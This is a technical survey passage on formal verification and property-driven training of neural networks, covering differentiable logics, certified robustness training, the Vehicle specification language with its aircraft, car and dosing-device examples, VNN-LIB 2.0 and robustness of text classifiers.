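Robustness is an "if" statement: if every pixel is within 0.1 of the original, then the output stays close. A literal DL2 translation has to negate the premise, which gives two factors for each pixel. When the pixel is within 0.1 of the original, their product is at most 0.01. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the loss is at most 0.01^784, or 10^−1568, times the violation. In standard double precision this rounds to 0, so training gets no gradient. (The formula that Ślusarz and colleagues print for this case uses the same expression for premise and conclusion, although the premise should be negated.) DL2 programs avoid the zero gradient by searching only within the 0.1 limit, where the premise is true, and applying the loss to the conclusion alone.

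Gradients also vanish in the fuzzy logics. Gödel logic takes the smaller of two values for "and". With values of 0.62 and 0.90, the second statement gets no gradient until the first value reaches the second. Łukasiewicz logic uses max(B + C − 1, 0), which is 0 when B is 0.5 and C is 0.4, and stays 0 if either improves slightly. Product logic multiplies the values, so a hundred statements with a value of 0.9 each give a conjunction of about 0.00003, and making one of them fully true barely changes that.

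### A conjunction that depends on its brackets

Ideally, the value of an "and" rises whenever one of its parts becomes truer. Varnai and Dimarogonas called this property shadow-lifting and in 2020 designed a conjunction to have it. Their logic, STL, is named after signal temporal logic, a language for describing how signals change over time. In STL, positive values count as true and negative ones as false. For positive values, "and" is a weighted average that gives lower values more weight.

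With the weighting parameter set to 1, STL gives 1.27 for "1 and 2". Its conjunction is not associative. For the values 1, 1 and 2, combining the first two first gives 1.27, but combining the last two first gives 1.12. Moving the brackets in a specification therefore changes the loss but not the meaning. The improvement is also limited to values that are close together. Raising the 2 in "1 and 2" to 3 lowers the result from 1.27 to 1.24.

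Varnai and Dimarogonas argued that no conjunction can combine shadow-lifting, associativity and idempotence, which means that "a and a" equals a. Ślusarz and colleagues reported that the published proof failed in their framework and left the question open. For a differentiable "and" of two statements, a short argument settles it. Associativity and idempotence give

a and (a and b) = (a and a) and b = a and b

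Let s be the slope of "a and b" in its second part where a = b. Differentiating both sides of "(a and b) and c = a and (b and c)" with respect to c, where a = b = c, gives s = s², so s is 0 or 1. The same argument applies to the first part. Since "a and a" equals a, the two slopes must add up to 1. One of them is therefore 0, and improving that part does not help.

### A common semantics

Before 2023, each logic had its own syntax and range of values, and none included "for every x" over real numbers in its language. Ślusarz and colleagues defined a single typed language, LDL, in which users can state robustness and then choose which logic to translate it with. This let them compare the logics directly.

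| Property | DL2 | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product | STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth enough for gradients, without quantifiers | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Shadow-lifting | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| "a and a" equals a | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Associative | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "For every" can be split across "and" | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Sound | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

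A logic is sound here if it gives the value for "true" only to provable formulas. Łukasiewicz logic computes "or" by adding the truth values of the statements it joins, up to a maximum of 1. Two false statements with values of 0.5 each therefore make a fully true "or", so training would stop with neither statement satisfied.

The fifth row concerns the logical equivalence of "every x satisfies B and C" and "every x satisfies B, and every x satisfies C". Suppose there are two inputs, and B fails by 1 on only the first and C fails by 1 on only the second. In DL2, the first statement has a loss of 1, which is the worst loss on a single input. The second has a loss of 2, which is the worst loss for B plus the worst loss for C.

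LDL's definition of "for every" has a more basic flaw. It is meant to give the value at the worst input, but as printed it integrates the value times the probability density over a ball around that input and takes the limit as the ball shrinks to a point. With an ordinary density, this limit is always 0, which means "true" in DL2. Dividing by the probability of the ball would fix the definition, and the soundness results for formulas with such quantifiers depend on a fix of this kind.

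Ślusarz and colleagues built LDL into Vehicle and tested the logics on a two-layer MNIST network. They used random inputs instead of searching for the worst ones, so the test does not show which logic works best for training.

### Machine-checked logics

Errors of this kind are easy to miss on paper, so it is worth having a computer check the proofs. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) does this for DL2, STL and four fuzzy logics, using the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq). Proving shadow-lifting for STL took a surprising amount of calculus, including L'Hôpital's rule, which the team had to add to the library.

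*A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), an extended version, describes errors and missing proof steps that the team found and fixed in earlier publications. It also connects the logics to residuated lattices, a kind of ordered algebra in which "and" determines "if". The matching "if" is the weakest statement that, joined to the premise by "and", yields the conclusion. When "and" adds losses, as in DL2, the matching "if" has a loss equal to the conclusion's loss minus the premise's, or 0 if that is negative. In the vehicle example this gives a loss of 0.5 at both d = 0.2 and d = 0.99, so violations near the edge now count in full. It still gives 0.4 at d = 1.1, where the rule does not apply, so this "if" is principled but does not remove the trade-off.

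Affeldt and colleagues also give rules of proof for DL2 and for a limiting case of STL in which "and" becomes the minimum. They think the original STL is unlikely to have such rules. This line of work still lacks a satisfactory treatment of the quantifiers "for every" and "there exists". Komendantskaya leads a project in the Safeguarded AI programme with Robert Atkey of Strathclyde, which ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists as "Quantitative Predicate Logic as a Foundation for Verified ML". Predicate logic is logic with such quantifiers, and in a quantitative one formulas take numbers as values.

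A separate group around Jacques Fleuriot at the University of Edinburgh checks the code as well as the mathematics. In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot (2022) used the proof assistant Isabelle to define a loss for rules about sequences of events, such as "always avoid this area and eventually reach that one". They proved the loss sound and differentiable. In 2025 the group extended this work to tensors, the arrays of numbers used in machine-learning software. According to the AI Modelling Lab's *formal verification* page, Isabelle generates a program that works with PyTorch, a standard training library, and the group has used it to plan trajectories.

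PyTorch itself remains unverified. IsaGrad, the group's next project, is a verified version of automatic differentiation, the procedure that calculates gradients during training. The group presented it in 2026 at LogicNN, a workshop on logic and neural networks, and described it as work in progress in the notice *IsaGrad paper presented at LogicNN, FLOC 2026*.

None of these proofs certifies a trained network. Even with a perfect loss, training only checks the inputs it samples, and a verifier must check the rest. A mistake in the loss therefore wastes training time but does not lead to a false certificate. Checking the logic is still useful because it ensures that training and verification target the same property.

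### Mixing an attack with a proven bound

Researchers from Oxford's optimisation group instead kept one property, robustness in an L-infinity ball, and tried to train networks that a verifier can prove robust. Ideally, training would minimise the highest loss in the ball. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the right class's probability, this amounts to training for SCR, because if the highest loss is below 0.654, the right class has a probability above 0.52 throughout the ball.

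Finding the worst loss exactly is as hard as verification. An attack may miss the worst input, so it gives only a lower bound on that loss. Training on this bound produces networks that withstand attacks but are hard to verify. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound, and training on it makes proofs easy but greatly reduces accuracy.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, mix the two with one coefficient, α. M. Pawan Kumar is a co-author, and Alessandro De Palma did part of the work at Oxford. The simplest version, MTL-IBP, is

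loss = (1 − α) × (loss under attack) + α × (loss from interval bounds)

CC-IBP mixes the margins between scores before calculating the loss, and Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by 1 under attack, but interval arithmetic can prove only that it trails by at most 4. The losses are 0.31 and 4.02 respectively. With α = 0.5, MTL-IBP gives a loss of 2.17, CC-IBP 1.70 and Exp-IBP 1.12.

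A mixed loss may be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network is robust. This isn't a problem, because a branch-and-bound verifier certifies the network after training. De Palma and colleagues even found that the mixture closest to the worst-case loss was not always the best one to train on.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Standard accuracy is the percentage of test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only the pictures for which a verifier also proves that the answer stays correct throughout the ball. The table gives both for two sizes of ball, in which each pixel value may change by up to 2 or up to 8 steps of an 8-bit image.

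| Method | Standard, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Standard, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 68.06% | 56.18% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| CC-IBP | 80.09% | 63.78% | 53.71% | 35.27% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| Exp-IBP | 80.61% | 61.65% | 53.97% | 35.04% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

SortNet is a network designed to be robust under L-infinity, while the others are ordinary ReLU networks. Mixing improved both standard and certified accuracy over interval bounds alone. Both gains were large for the small ball, but certified accuracy improved only slightly for the large one. The best α was roughly 0.01 or less for the small ball with MTL-IBP and CC-IBP, and around 0.5 for the large one. Standard accuracy fell steadily as α rose. The team chose α on the same images it used for the final test, as is common practice, so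 the figures are probably a little too high.

On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the best of the three methods reached a standard accuracy of 22.73% and a certified accuracy of 13.30% for changes of a single step.

Some of the improvement over earlier methods may come from better tuning. *CTBENCH* (2024) gave all methods the same training schedule and verifier and tuned each one carefully. Almost all then did better than their published results, and the recent methods' lead shrank considerably.

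In 2026, researchers improved on the mixed losses by adding a teacher network, which has the same design but is trained only against attacks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, trains the new network to produce activations like the teacher's in its last hidden layer, while interval bounds keep it verifiable. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, match the teacher's class probabilities instead. In a like-for-like comparison, matching probabilities gave certified accuracy up to 5.40 percentage points higher than matching activations. Their method, AD-CERT, also set new records for ReLU networks on several benchmarks. De Palma writes that verifiability "still comes at a significant cost in standard performance".

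### Accuracy, and the letter of the property

The most obvious objection to training for a property is the loss of accuracy. Networks trained without regard to robustness classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. At 8/255, the networks in the table get roughly half of them wrong, and few people would accept that error rate in exchange for a proof for a third of the answers. The trade is more reasonable at 2/255, though the guarantee then covers only barely visible changes.

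Weaker training can leave accuracy almost unchanged. On the pictures of clothes, Casadio and colleagues' networks had an accuracy of 88.2% after either ordinary training or training for SR, and 86.6% after training for LR. On the traffic signs, accuracy rose slightly, from 92.4% after ordinary training to 93.3% with SR and 93.1% with LR. But the networks trained for SR and LR had far fewer provably stable decisions. Adversarial training reduced accuracy to 85.1% on the clothes and 83.5% on the signs.

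The other objection is that a network may satisfy a property in a way that defeats its purpose. A network that gives the same output for every picture satisfies both SR and LR. A network can also be made to satisfy SR without changing any of its decisions. Suppose a small alteration to a picture changes the scores from (30, 10) to (10, 30). Each score changes by 20, which violates SR with a limit of 10. Dividing the last layer's weights and biases by 100 turns the scores into (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3). Each score now changes by 0.2, so SR holds, but the alteration still reverses the answer. Some of the high SR percentages in the 2021 experiments may have arisen this way.

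A network can also satisfy an "if" rule by never meeting its condition. For example, it can satisfy "when the network reports an obstacle, it must brake" by never reporting an obstacle. The loss on the data discourages such solutions, because a network that ignores obstacles gets training examples wrong. How well this works depends on the weights α and β and on whether the examples include enough obstacles.

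Certified accuracy is harder to satisfy trivially, because the label must be correct as well as stable. A network that labels every picture "cat" would score 10% on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test pictures are cats.

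## Languages for stating what a network must do

Someone may need the same property to train a network, to verify it and to reason about the program that uses it. Training libraries take the property as a numerical loss, verifiers as a list of inequalities and proof assistants as a logical statement. Someone who writes out all three versions can rely only on their own judgement to tell whether the versions agree.

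Most verifiers read VNN-LIB, the format used in the competition. In the original version, a query is a list of constraints on the network's inputs (X0, X1, ...) and outputs (Y0, Y1, ...). The network is stored in a separate file in ONNX, a common format. The verifier searches for inputs that meet all the constraints, so to prove that a property always holds, the user has to write its negation. The property holds if no solution exists.

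Local robustness can be stated in one line of mathematics, but VNN-LIB requires a lower and upper limit for every pixel, which makes 1,568 limits for an MNIST digit. Readers are unlikely to spot a mistake in the full query, which Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, estimate at a couple of thousand lines.

### Networks with types

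The Edinburgh group first tried to write the property into the network's type. A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached, such as "integers greater than five", and an SMT solver checks the condition. In *Neural networks, secure by construction* (2020), Kokke, Komendantskaya and colleagues presented two libraries that apply this idea to networks. StarChild is written in F*, the language already used to prove the AND unit robust, and Lazuli is written in Liquid Haskell.

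The example on the *Lazuli* page at Ecosyste.ms is another single unit. Its weighted sum is 17,561.5 × (A + B) − 25,993.1, which a sigmoid (an S-shaped activation function) converts to a number between 0 and 1. The sum is positive when A + B exceeds about 1.48, so the unit computes AND. It would fail the group's earlier test, which required an output of 1 from A = B = 0.7 upwards.

With refinement types, the property is part of the program, and the compiler checks both together. But a general-purpose solver then has to handle all the network's arithmetic. StarChild's documentation includes two models trained on pictures of clothes and notes that F* "chokes up" on the larger one. Komendantskaya, Kokke and Kienitz (2020) still argued that verification methods for networks need this kind of language support. The group's next tool kept the typed language but used a specialised verifier for the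 network.

### Vehicle

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2022) introduced the tool Vehicle in the first of several papers of that name. It is a functional language, so a specification consists mostly of function definitions. The user writes the property once, and the compiler translates it for each purpose.

| Purpose | What the compiler produces |
|---|---|
| Training | a loss function, by means of a differentiable logic |
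| Verification | queries for the verifier Marabou |
| Proof about the whole program | code for the proof assistant Agda |

Vehicle cannot prove anything that Marabou cannot. Marabou accepts only linear constraints and cannot handle statements such as "for every x there is a y". If a specification contains a nonlinear constraint or a statement of this kind, the compiler rejects it and identifies the part responsible, which is useful because some specifications run to more than 300 lines.

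### Property 3 of ACAS Xu, line by line

Vehicle's tutorial uses one of the ACAS Xu properties from *Reluplex*. In the ACAS Xu networks, the advice with the lowest score is the one given. The property is that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score if the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards one's own.

The specification begins with types. The line `type Input = Tensor Real [5]` defines an input as a list of five real numbers, and the output has the same form. Because the compiler knows the length, it reports any reference to a sixth number as an error. The line `@network acasXu : Input -> Output` declares the network without defining it. The user supplies the network file later and can check several networks against one specification.

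Next, the five inputs are named: distance, angle to the other aircraft, its heading, own speed and the other aircraft's speed. Comments give the units as metres, radians and metres per second. The compiler ignores these comments, which seem to be wrong. The property concerns speeds of 960 and more, which in metres per second would be almost three times the speed of sound, so the figures are probably in feet.

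The network was trained on scaled numbers, so the specification includes a function that subtracts a mean from each input and divides the result by a range. For distance, the mean is 19,791.091 and the range is 60,261. A distance of 1,500 becomes (1,500 − 19,791.091) / 60,261, or about −0.3035.

Two more functions define "directly ahead" and "moving towards", and a third limits each input to its permitted range. The table shows the combined conditions, with the network's inputs calculated from the tutorial's constants.

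| Quantity | In the specification | At the network's input |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.303531 to −0.298553 |
| Angle to the other aircraft | −0.06 to 0.06 | −0.009549 to 0.009549 |
| Heading of the other aircraft | 3.10 to π | 0.493380 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 | 0.275 to 0.458333 |
| Speed of the other aircraft | 960 to 1,200 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The property begins with `forall x`, which here covers infinitely many inputs. For each x that meets the conditions, it requires `not (minimalScore clearOfConflict x)`. The function `minimalScore` is true if the given score is strictly lower than the other four. The property therefore holds when "clear of conflict" ties for the lowest score, although the system might still choose it.

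To check this, Vehicle negates the statement. Marabou has to look for five numbers within the limits in the right-hand column that satisfy

y₀ < y₁, y₀ < y₂, y₀ < y₃ and y₀ < y₄

where y₀ is the score for "clear of conflict". All these conditions must hold together, so one query is enough.

For the network in the tutorial, Marabou finds a solution, and Vehicle converts it back into the original units. The distance is about 1,799.99, the angle 0.057, the heading 3.09999732 and the speeds 980 and 960. The heading is slightly below the required 3.10, so strictly speaking this input is not a counterexample. Rounding appears to be the cause, because converting 0.493380 back gives exactly the printed heading. There is probably a genuine violation nearby, but confirming it would require running the network on an input within the limits.

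The scaling of the aircraft's own speed raises a more serious doubt. The tutorial uses a mean of 650 and a range from 0 to 1,200, but 650 is the midpoint between 100 and 1,200. If the network was trained with a range of 1,100, the correct limits are 0.3 and 0.5, and the query partly covers the wrong region. A verifier cannot detect this because the query is well formed, and the type-checker cannot because scaled and unscaled inputs have the same type. A specification in familiar units is much easier to review than a raw query, but someone who knows the system still has to review it.

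### The embedding gap

The embedding gap is the mismatch between quantities that people can reason about and the vectors a network receives. For example, a pilot could check whether a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 is a sensible definition of the danger zone, but could do little with an input value of −0.303531. In the 2025 version of *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues describe the gap more exactly as a missing step in a proof.

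Let e be the function that prepares inputs for the network f, and let u turn the network's outputs back into meaningful quantities. The rest of the program is s. Let Ψ be the property wanted of the whole program, Φ a property of the network's task in meaningful units, and Ξ a property of the bare network. The proof then needs three statements:

Ξ(f)

for every network g, Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)

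for every function h, Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h))

A verifier can prove the top statement, and a person with a proof assistant can prove the bottom one. Neither tool suits the middle statement, because verifiers are not designed to reason about the code in e and u. In a proof assistant, someone would have to write out and handle Ξ, which has thousands of unreadable constraints.

Vehicle avoids this by calculating Ξ from Φ, e and u. It solves the equations in e for the meaningful quantities and substitutes the results, so only the network's own inputs and outputs remain. *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) describes this translation. If e or u is not linear, the compiler must reject the specification.

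Inputs that are not naturally numbers cause a different problem. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a yes-or-no input that the network receives as 0 or 1. Most users let the verifier search all the values in between, so it may report a violation at a meaningless value such as 0.97. Allowing only 0 and 1 avoids this but requires a separate case for each combination of values, which means 1,024 cases for ten such inputs.

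### A car in a cross-wind

The main example in the Vehicle papers has all three parts. It is adapted from a problem that Boyer, Green and Moore published in 1990. A car drives along a straight road that is 6 units wide, so its sideways position p must stay between −3 and 3. A cross-wind w pushes it, and a sensor measures its position with some error. At each time step, the model updates four numbers:

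w′ = w + a

p′ = p + v + w′

r′ = p′ + b′

v′ = v + c(r′, r)

Here a is the change in the wind, b′ the sensor's error, r′ the new reading and v the car's sideways velocity. The network c takes the new and previous readings and returns a change in velocity. All the variables start at 0.

The property Ψ is that the car never leaves the road if the wind never changes by more than 1 per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. To prove it, Daggitt and colleagues need only one fact about the network, which is Φ. For all readings x and y between −3.25 and 3.25,

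|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

where x is the new reading and y the previous one.

In the later papers, the network receives x₀ = (x + 4)/8 and x₁ = (y + 4)/8. Then x = 8x₀ − 4 and y = 8x₁ − 4, so the expression inside the bars becomes c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. Vehicle generates two queries, both with x₀ and x₁ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. The first has a solution if c + 16x₀ − 8x₁ can be 2.75 or less, and the second if it can be 5.25 or more. If neither has a solution, Φ holds. In the 2022 paper, Marabou proved Φ for a network with more than 20,000 nodes.

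The rest of the proof is about the program. By the second equation, v + w′ equals p′ − p. The position one step later is therefore

p″ = p′ + v′ + w″ = 2p′ − p + c(r′, r) + a″

Replacing each position by the reading minus its error gives

p″ = [c(r′, r) + 2r′ − r] − 2b′ + b + a″

By Φ, the bracket is strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The errors add at most 0.5 and 0.25, and the wind at most 1, so p″ is strictly between −3 and 3. The next reading is then between −3.25 and 3.25, so Φ applies again at the next step and at every step after that. At the first step, the wind can move the car by at most 1. The Agda proof uses the same kind of induction and works for any function c that satisfies Φ.

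Vehicle joins the two halves by exporting Φ to Agda and presenting the network as a function whose inner workings are hidden from Agda. When Agda checks the proof, it calls Vehicle to confirm that Φ has been verified. Running Marabou every time would take too long, so Vehicle looks up the stored result and checks that the hash of the network's file, a kind of digital fingerprint, has not changed. If someone has retrained the network since, the hash no longer matches and Agda rejects the proof.

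### What the car proof assumes

The proof has no margin, since 1.25 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 is exactly 3. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.3, the sum would be 3.15 and the proof would fail. Readings could then also fall outside the range that Marabou checked.

The wind may grow without limit as long as it does so gradually. After 100 steps it could push the car sideways by 100 units per step, and in the model the car can still steer against it. The modelled car can also react very quickly. If the reading jumps from −3.25 to 3.25, Φ requires the sideways velocity to change by between 8.5 and 11 units in a single step. The modelled car has no width, so half of a real car could be over the edge while its centre is still on the road.

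The problem doesn't need a network either, because the formula c = y − 2x makes the expression in Φ exactly 0. Daggitt and colleagues admit in the 2022 paper that the network's size is "complete overkill", and explain that they wanted an example short enough to print. The method is more interesting when the network also has to steer the car to waypoints or around obstacles, because a network that satisfies Φ would still keep the car on the road, whatever else it learned.

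The result also depends on the soundness of the verifier, Marabou, because Agda accepts its answer without checking it. The Vehicle team has proved in Agda that its translations into queries and loss functions agree with the specification, but has not proved this for the translation into Agda code. These proofs treat numbers as exact, so they don't account for rounding in real networks.

Even with such proofs, printed examples need checking. A draft of *Vehicle* by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) includes a loss function that multiplies the penalty for falling below −1.25 by a factor that is 0 whenever both readings are within range, so training with it would never correct such a violation. The 2025 version avoids this by sampling only from the permitted range, as DL2 programs do for robustness.

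### CAISAR and the remaining gaps

The closest alternative to Vehicle is CAISAR, from the French Atomic Energy Commission. It extends WhyML, an established language for verifying ordinary programs. Like Vehicle, it lets users define a property once and apply it to a whole data set, and a property can involve several networks. Cordeiro and colleagues write that CAISAR connects to many more verifiers than Vehicle does and can make them work together. But its types do not record the length of an input, so it misses some errors that Vehicle's compiler catches.

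The same paper lists five problems that a complete system would have to solve, and marks which tools address each at least in part.

| Problem | Vehicle | CAISAR | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact meaning of specifications | yes | yes | no | no |
| Embedding gap | yes | no | no | no |
| Differences between the verified and the running network | no | yes | yes | no |
| Proofs that another program can check | no | no | yes | no |
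| Training for the property | yes | no | no | no |

Developers of Vehicle, CAISAR and Marabou wrote this assessment together, so it isn't independent, but it doesn't favour any one of their tools. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, addresses none of the five, because its developers have concentrated on speed and larger networks.

The third row also covers problems other than rounding. Converting a trained network to ONNX is largely manual work, and ONNX does not fix the order of arithmetic operations. Its documentation defines convolution, the main operation in image networks, in one sentence, without a formula. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a study in which running the same training on different platforms gave accuracies that differed by 2.9%.

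Their ideal is a single language for training, specification and proof, in which types would carry all the guarantees. They concede that replacing the existing tools would be hard, and consider exact interfaces between those tools more realistic for now.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

One such interface is *VNN-LIB 2.0*. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain that the old version had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants. It also allowed only one network per query, did not distinguish between kinds of number, and did not define exactly what a query means.

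In the new version, a query begins by declaring each network, with the type and shape of its inputs and outputs. A query can include two copies of one network so that users can compare them. For a network that controls braking, for example, a user can give one copy a nearer obstacle than the other and ask whether that copy ever brakes less. Previously, users had to merge the two copies into a new network file and verify that instead.

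Queries can now also specify number types such as 32-bit floating point, which require a verifier to account for rounding. Most verifiers cannot do this, so there is a separate type called `real`, which lets the verifier calculate as if numbers were exact. Anyone who uses it accepts that the result may not hold for the running network. The type makes the assumption of exact arithmetic explicit but doesn't solve the rounding problem.

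Roy and colleagues checked the definitions for consistency in Agda. The meaning of a query still depends on ONNX, which has no formal definition, so the standard lists only what a definition of ONNX would have to supply. Users still have to negate their properties and constrain pixels one at a time, so languages like Vehicle are still useful. According to Daggitt's slides *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (2026), Vehicle now produces queries in the new format.

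### Other proof assistants and a dosing device

Agda was a poor choice for physical systems because its standard library lacks real numbers. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues therefore also connected Vehicle to Rocq, Isabelle and Imandra, and proved the car theorem in all four systems (*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, 2026). Each connection took fewer than 1,000 lines in the compiler, compared with about 60,000 for training and verification. The Isabelle and Imandra connections do not yet include the check that detects a retrained network.

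Competing tools calculate step by step which states a system can reach. They run automatically, but their guarantees rarely extend beyond a few hundred steps. A proof by induction has no such limit, though a person has to find it.

The paper's new example is a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. Time is continuous here. After a dose D, the concentration rises and then falls according to

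C(t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

where V is the blood volume and kₐ and kₑ are the rates at which the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. The peak comes at t = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ).

Marabou must prove that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak never exceeds a safe limit. The paper's sample command sets kₐ to 3.5 and kₑ to 4.5, which gives a peak of about 0.32 D/V. If the limit is 20 and the concentration is already 12, the next dose can be at most about 25V. The roughly 1,200-line Rocq proof then shows that the total concentration stays below the limit after any number of doses. It requires the device to wait until each dose has passed its peak before giving the next. The concentration from earlier doses can then only fall, so it is highest when the new dose is given.

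Daggitt and colleagues trained a small network through Vehicle, and Marabou verified it. They believe this is the first proof of its kind in a general-purpose proof assistant. The proof is not evidence that such a device would be safe for patients. The training data were simulated, and the proof assumes that the device's concentration reading is exact, whereas the car example allowed for sensor error. The Rocq proof covers all positive, unequal rates, but Marabou's result applies only to the rates entered. The theorem rules out only overdoses, so a network that never gave antibiotic would satisfy it.

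Use outside the research group still seems limited. In his slides, Daggitt mentions 22 contributors from seven universities, courses at the University of Edinburgh, and users at Imandra and an industrial research laboratory in Cambridge. He also lists network intrusion detection and a drone controller as real-world uses, but gives no results.

### Who can define a pedestrian?

The networks in the aircraft, the car and the dosing device each receive a few measurements, each with a meaning, so an expert can state what should happen. The expert may still be wrong, as with the faulty ACAS Xu property.

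Suppose that a network receives a camera picture and must make a car brake for pedestrians. It would be easy to write a rule in Vehicle that, for every valid picture `x`, the network must brake if `containsPedestrian x` is true. But somebody would have to define `containsPedestrian`, a function that takes a list of pixel values and returns true or false. The network was trained to approximate this function because nobody knew how to write one that the car could use instead.

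Komendantskaya and Guy Katz, who co-developed Reluplex, led a project on this difficulty, which Imperial College London's project page calls "the problem of the missing spec". *Vehicle* acknowledges that its method is not easily applicable to vision or language, which lack clear criteria for a correct answer.

Cordeiro and colleagues explain that a specification should cover the inputs the network will actually meet, but in most cases nobody has a mathematical definition of that set, so people approximate it by small regions around known examples. For pictures, this usually means requiring robustness around labelled ones, and a few lines of Vehicle can apply that property to a whole data set. Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out that new pictures will mostly lie outside those regions.

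A second network could also define `containsPedestrian`, but the specification would then include that network's mistakes. Other properties need no such definition. One can require that a network's answer never changes abruptly anywhere, or that a compressed network agrees with the original. These properties are worth having, but neither requires the network to recognise pedestrians.

An assumption can also hide the problem. The car proof assumes that the position sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25. If that sensor is a camera with its own network, proving the assumption requires defining how a road looks from every position in every kind of weather. Daggitt and colleagues cite other researchers' statistical guarantees for such networks as a complement to Vehicle, but the theorem assumes that every reading is accurate. If each reading is independently accurate with a probability of 99.99%,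 the chance that 10,000 in a row are accurate is 37%.

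## Robustness for text, where distance is not meaning

Researchers can verify robustness within small norm balls around pictures even if they cannot define a pedestrian. This doesn't work for sentences. Adding one word to "the film was good" reverses its meaning in "the film was not good", while "an enjoyable thriller" means much the same as the original but shares no words with it.

Suppose a program represents a sentence by counting how often each word occurs in it. Under L1, the negated sentence is at distance 1 from the original, because it changes one count. The paraphrase is at distance 7, because it removes four words and adds three. Any ball around the original large enough to contain the paraphrase also contains the negation, so a classifier that is robust on this ball must get the negation wrong.

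### Words and sentences as vectors

Most text classifiers use embeddings instead of counts. A word embedding gives each word in a fixed vocabulary a vector, typically of 50 to 300 numbers. At 50 numbers per word, a text of 25 words becomes 1,250 numbers. GloVe, a widely used embedding, calculates the vectors from how often words occur near each other. "Good" and "bad" occur in the same contexts, so their vectors can be close together.

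A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents a whole sentence. Sentence-BERT, for example, is a neural network trained to produce similar vectors for sentences with similar meanings. It does this only approximately, since nobody has an exact measure of similarity in meaning.

With either kind, almost every vector in a norm ball corresponds to no text. The point halfway between "good" and "nice" is not a word, whereas darkening a picture slightly still gives a picture. This makes the embedding gap harder to close than in Vehicle's examples, because Vehicle can undo the scaling of an aircraft's speed, but no general method turns a vector back into a sentence.

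### A safe radius for reviews and news

La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, applied the Oxford group's maximum safe radius to text. The user selects one or more words, and only their vectors can change. The team divided the radius by the diameter of the embedding space, so a value above 1 means any other word could replace the selected one without changing the classification.

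For lower bounds, they adapted two existing tools, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for recurrent ones. Both use linear bounds, so neither requires a Lipschitz constant. For upper bounds, they used Monte Carlo tree search, as in DeepGame. The search tries up to 1,000 or 10,000 of a word's nearest neighbours and discards replacements that don't fit the grammar.

The team trained more than 20 networks on four collections of texts. The next table gives averages over 100 texts from each collection, using 50-dimensional GloVe vectors. A replacement succeeds if it changes the predicted class.

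| Data | Words used per text, at most | Proven safe radius | Texts with a successful one-word replacement | Words with a successful replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 100 | 0.018 | 39.7% | 5.1% |
| AG News | 49 | 0.005 | 22.4% | 10.8% |
| SST (short film reviews) | 25 | 0.007 | 81.1% | 37.4% |
| NEWS | 14 | 0.001 | 96.5% | 34.0% |

The average upper bound for SST was 0.646, far above the proven lower bound of 0.007, largely because La Malfa and colleagues counted every word without a successful replacement as 1. If 62.6% of the words count as 1, the others must average about 0.05, so the bounds were much closer where the search succeeded.

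The proven radius shrank as the embedding's dimension grew. On SST, with an embedding trained together with the classifier, it fell from 0.278 for vectors of five numbers to 0.002 for vectors of 100. Counter-fitting, which moves synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart, could as much as double the proven radius for small embeddings but helped less with large ones.

A larger safe radius is not always better for text. For some words in IMDB reviews, the lower bound on this radius exceeded the diameter, so no replacement could change the answer. Such a guarantee would cover replacing "good" with "terrible". The answer should perhaps stay the same after that change in a long review full of praise, but in a review of four words, the guarantee would show that the classifier ignores the word that matters.

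A word replacement that changes the classification does not always reveal a fault in the network. Replacing "art" with "graffiti" in "this is art paying homage to art" changed the classification from positive to negative, which is clearly wrong. But in another review, the search replaced "many" with "worst", and a negative classification may then be right. The filter checks grammar but not meaning, and the team acknowledged that judging meaning would require considering the context.

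### Robustness to a linguistic rule

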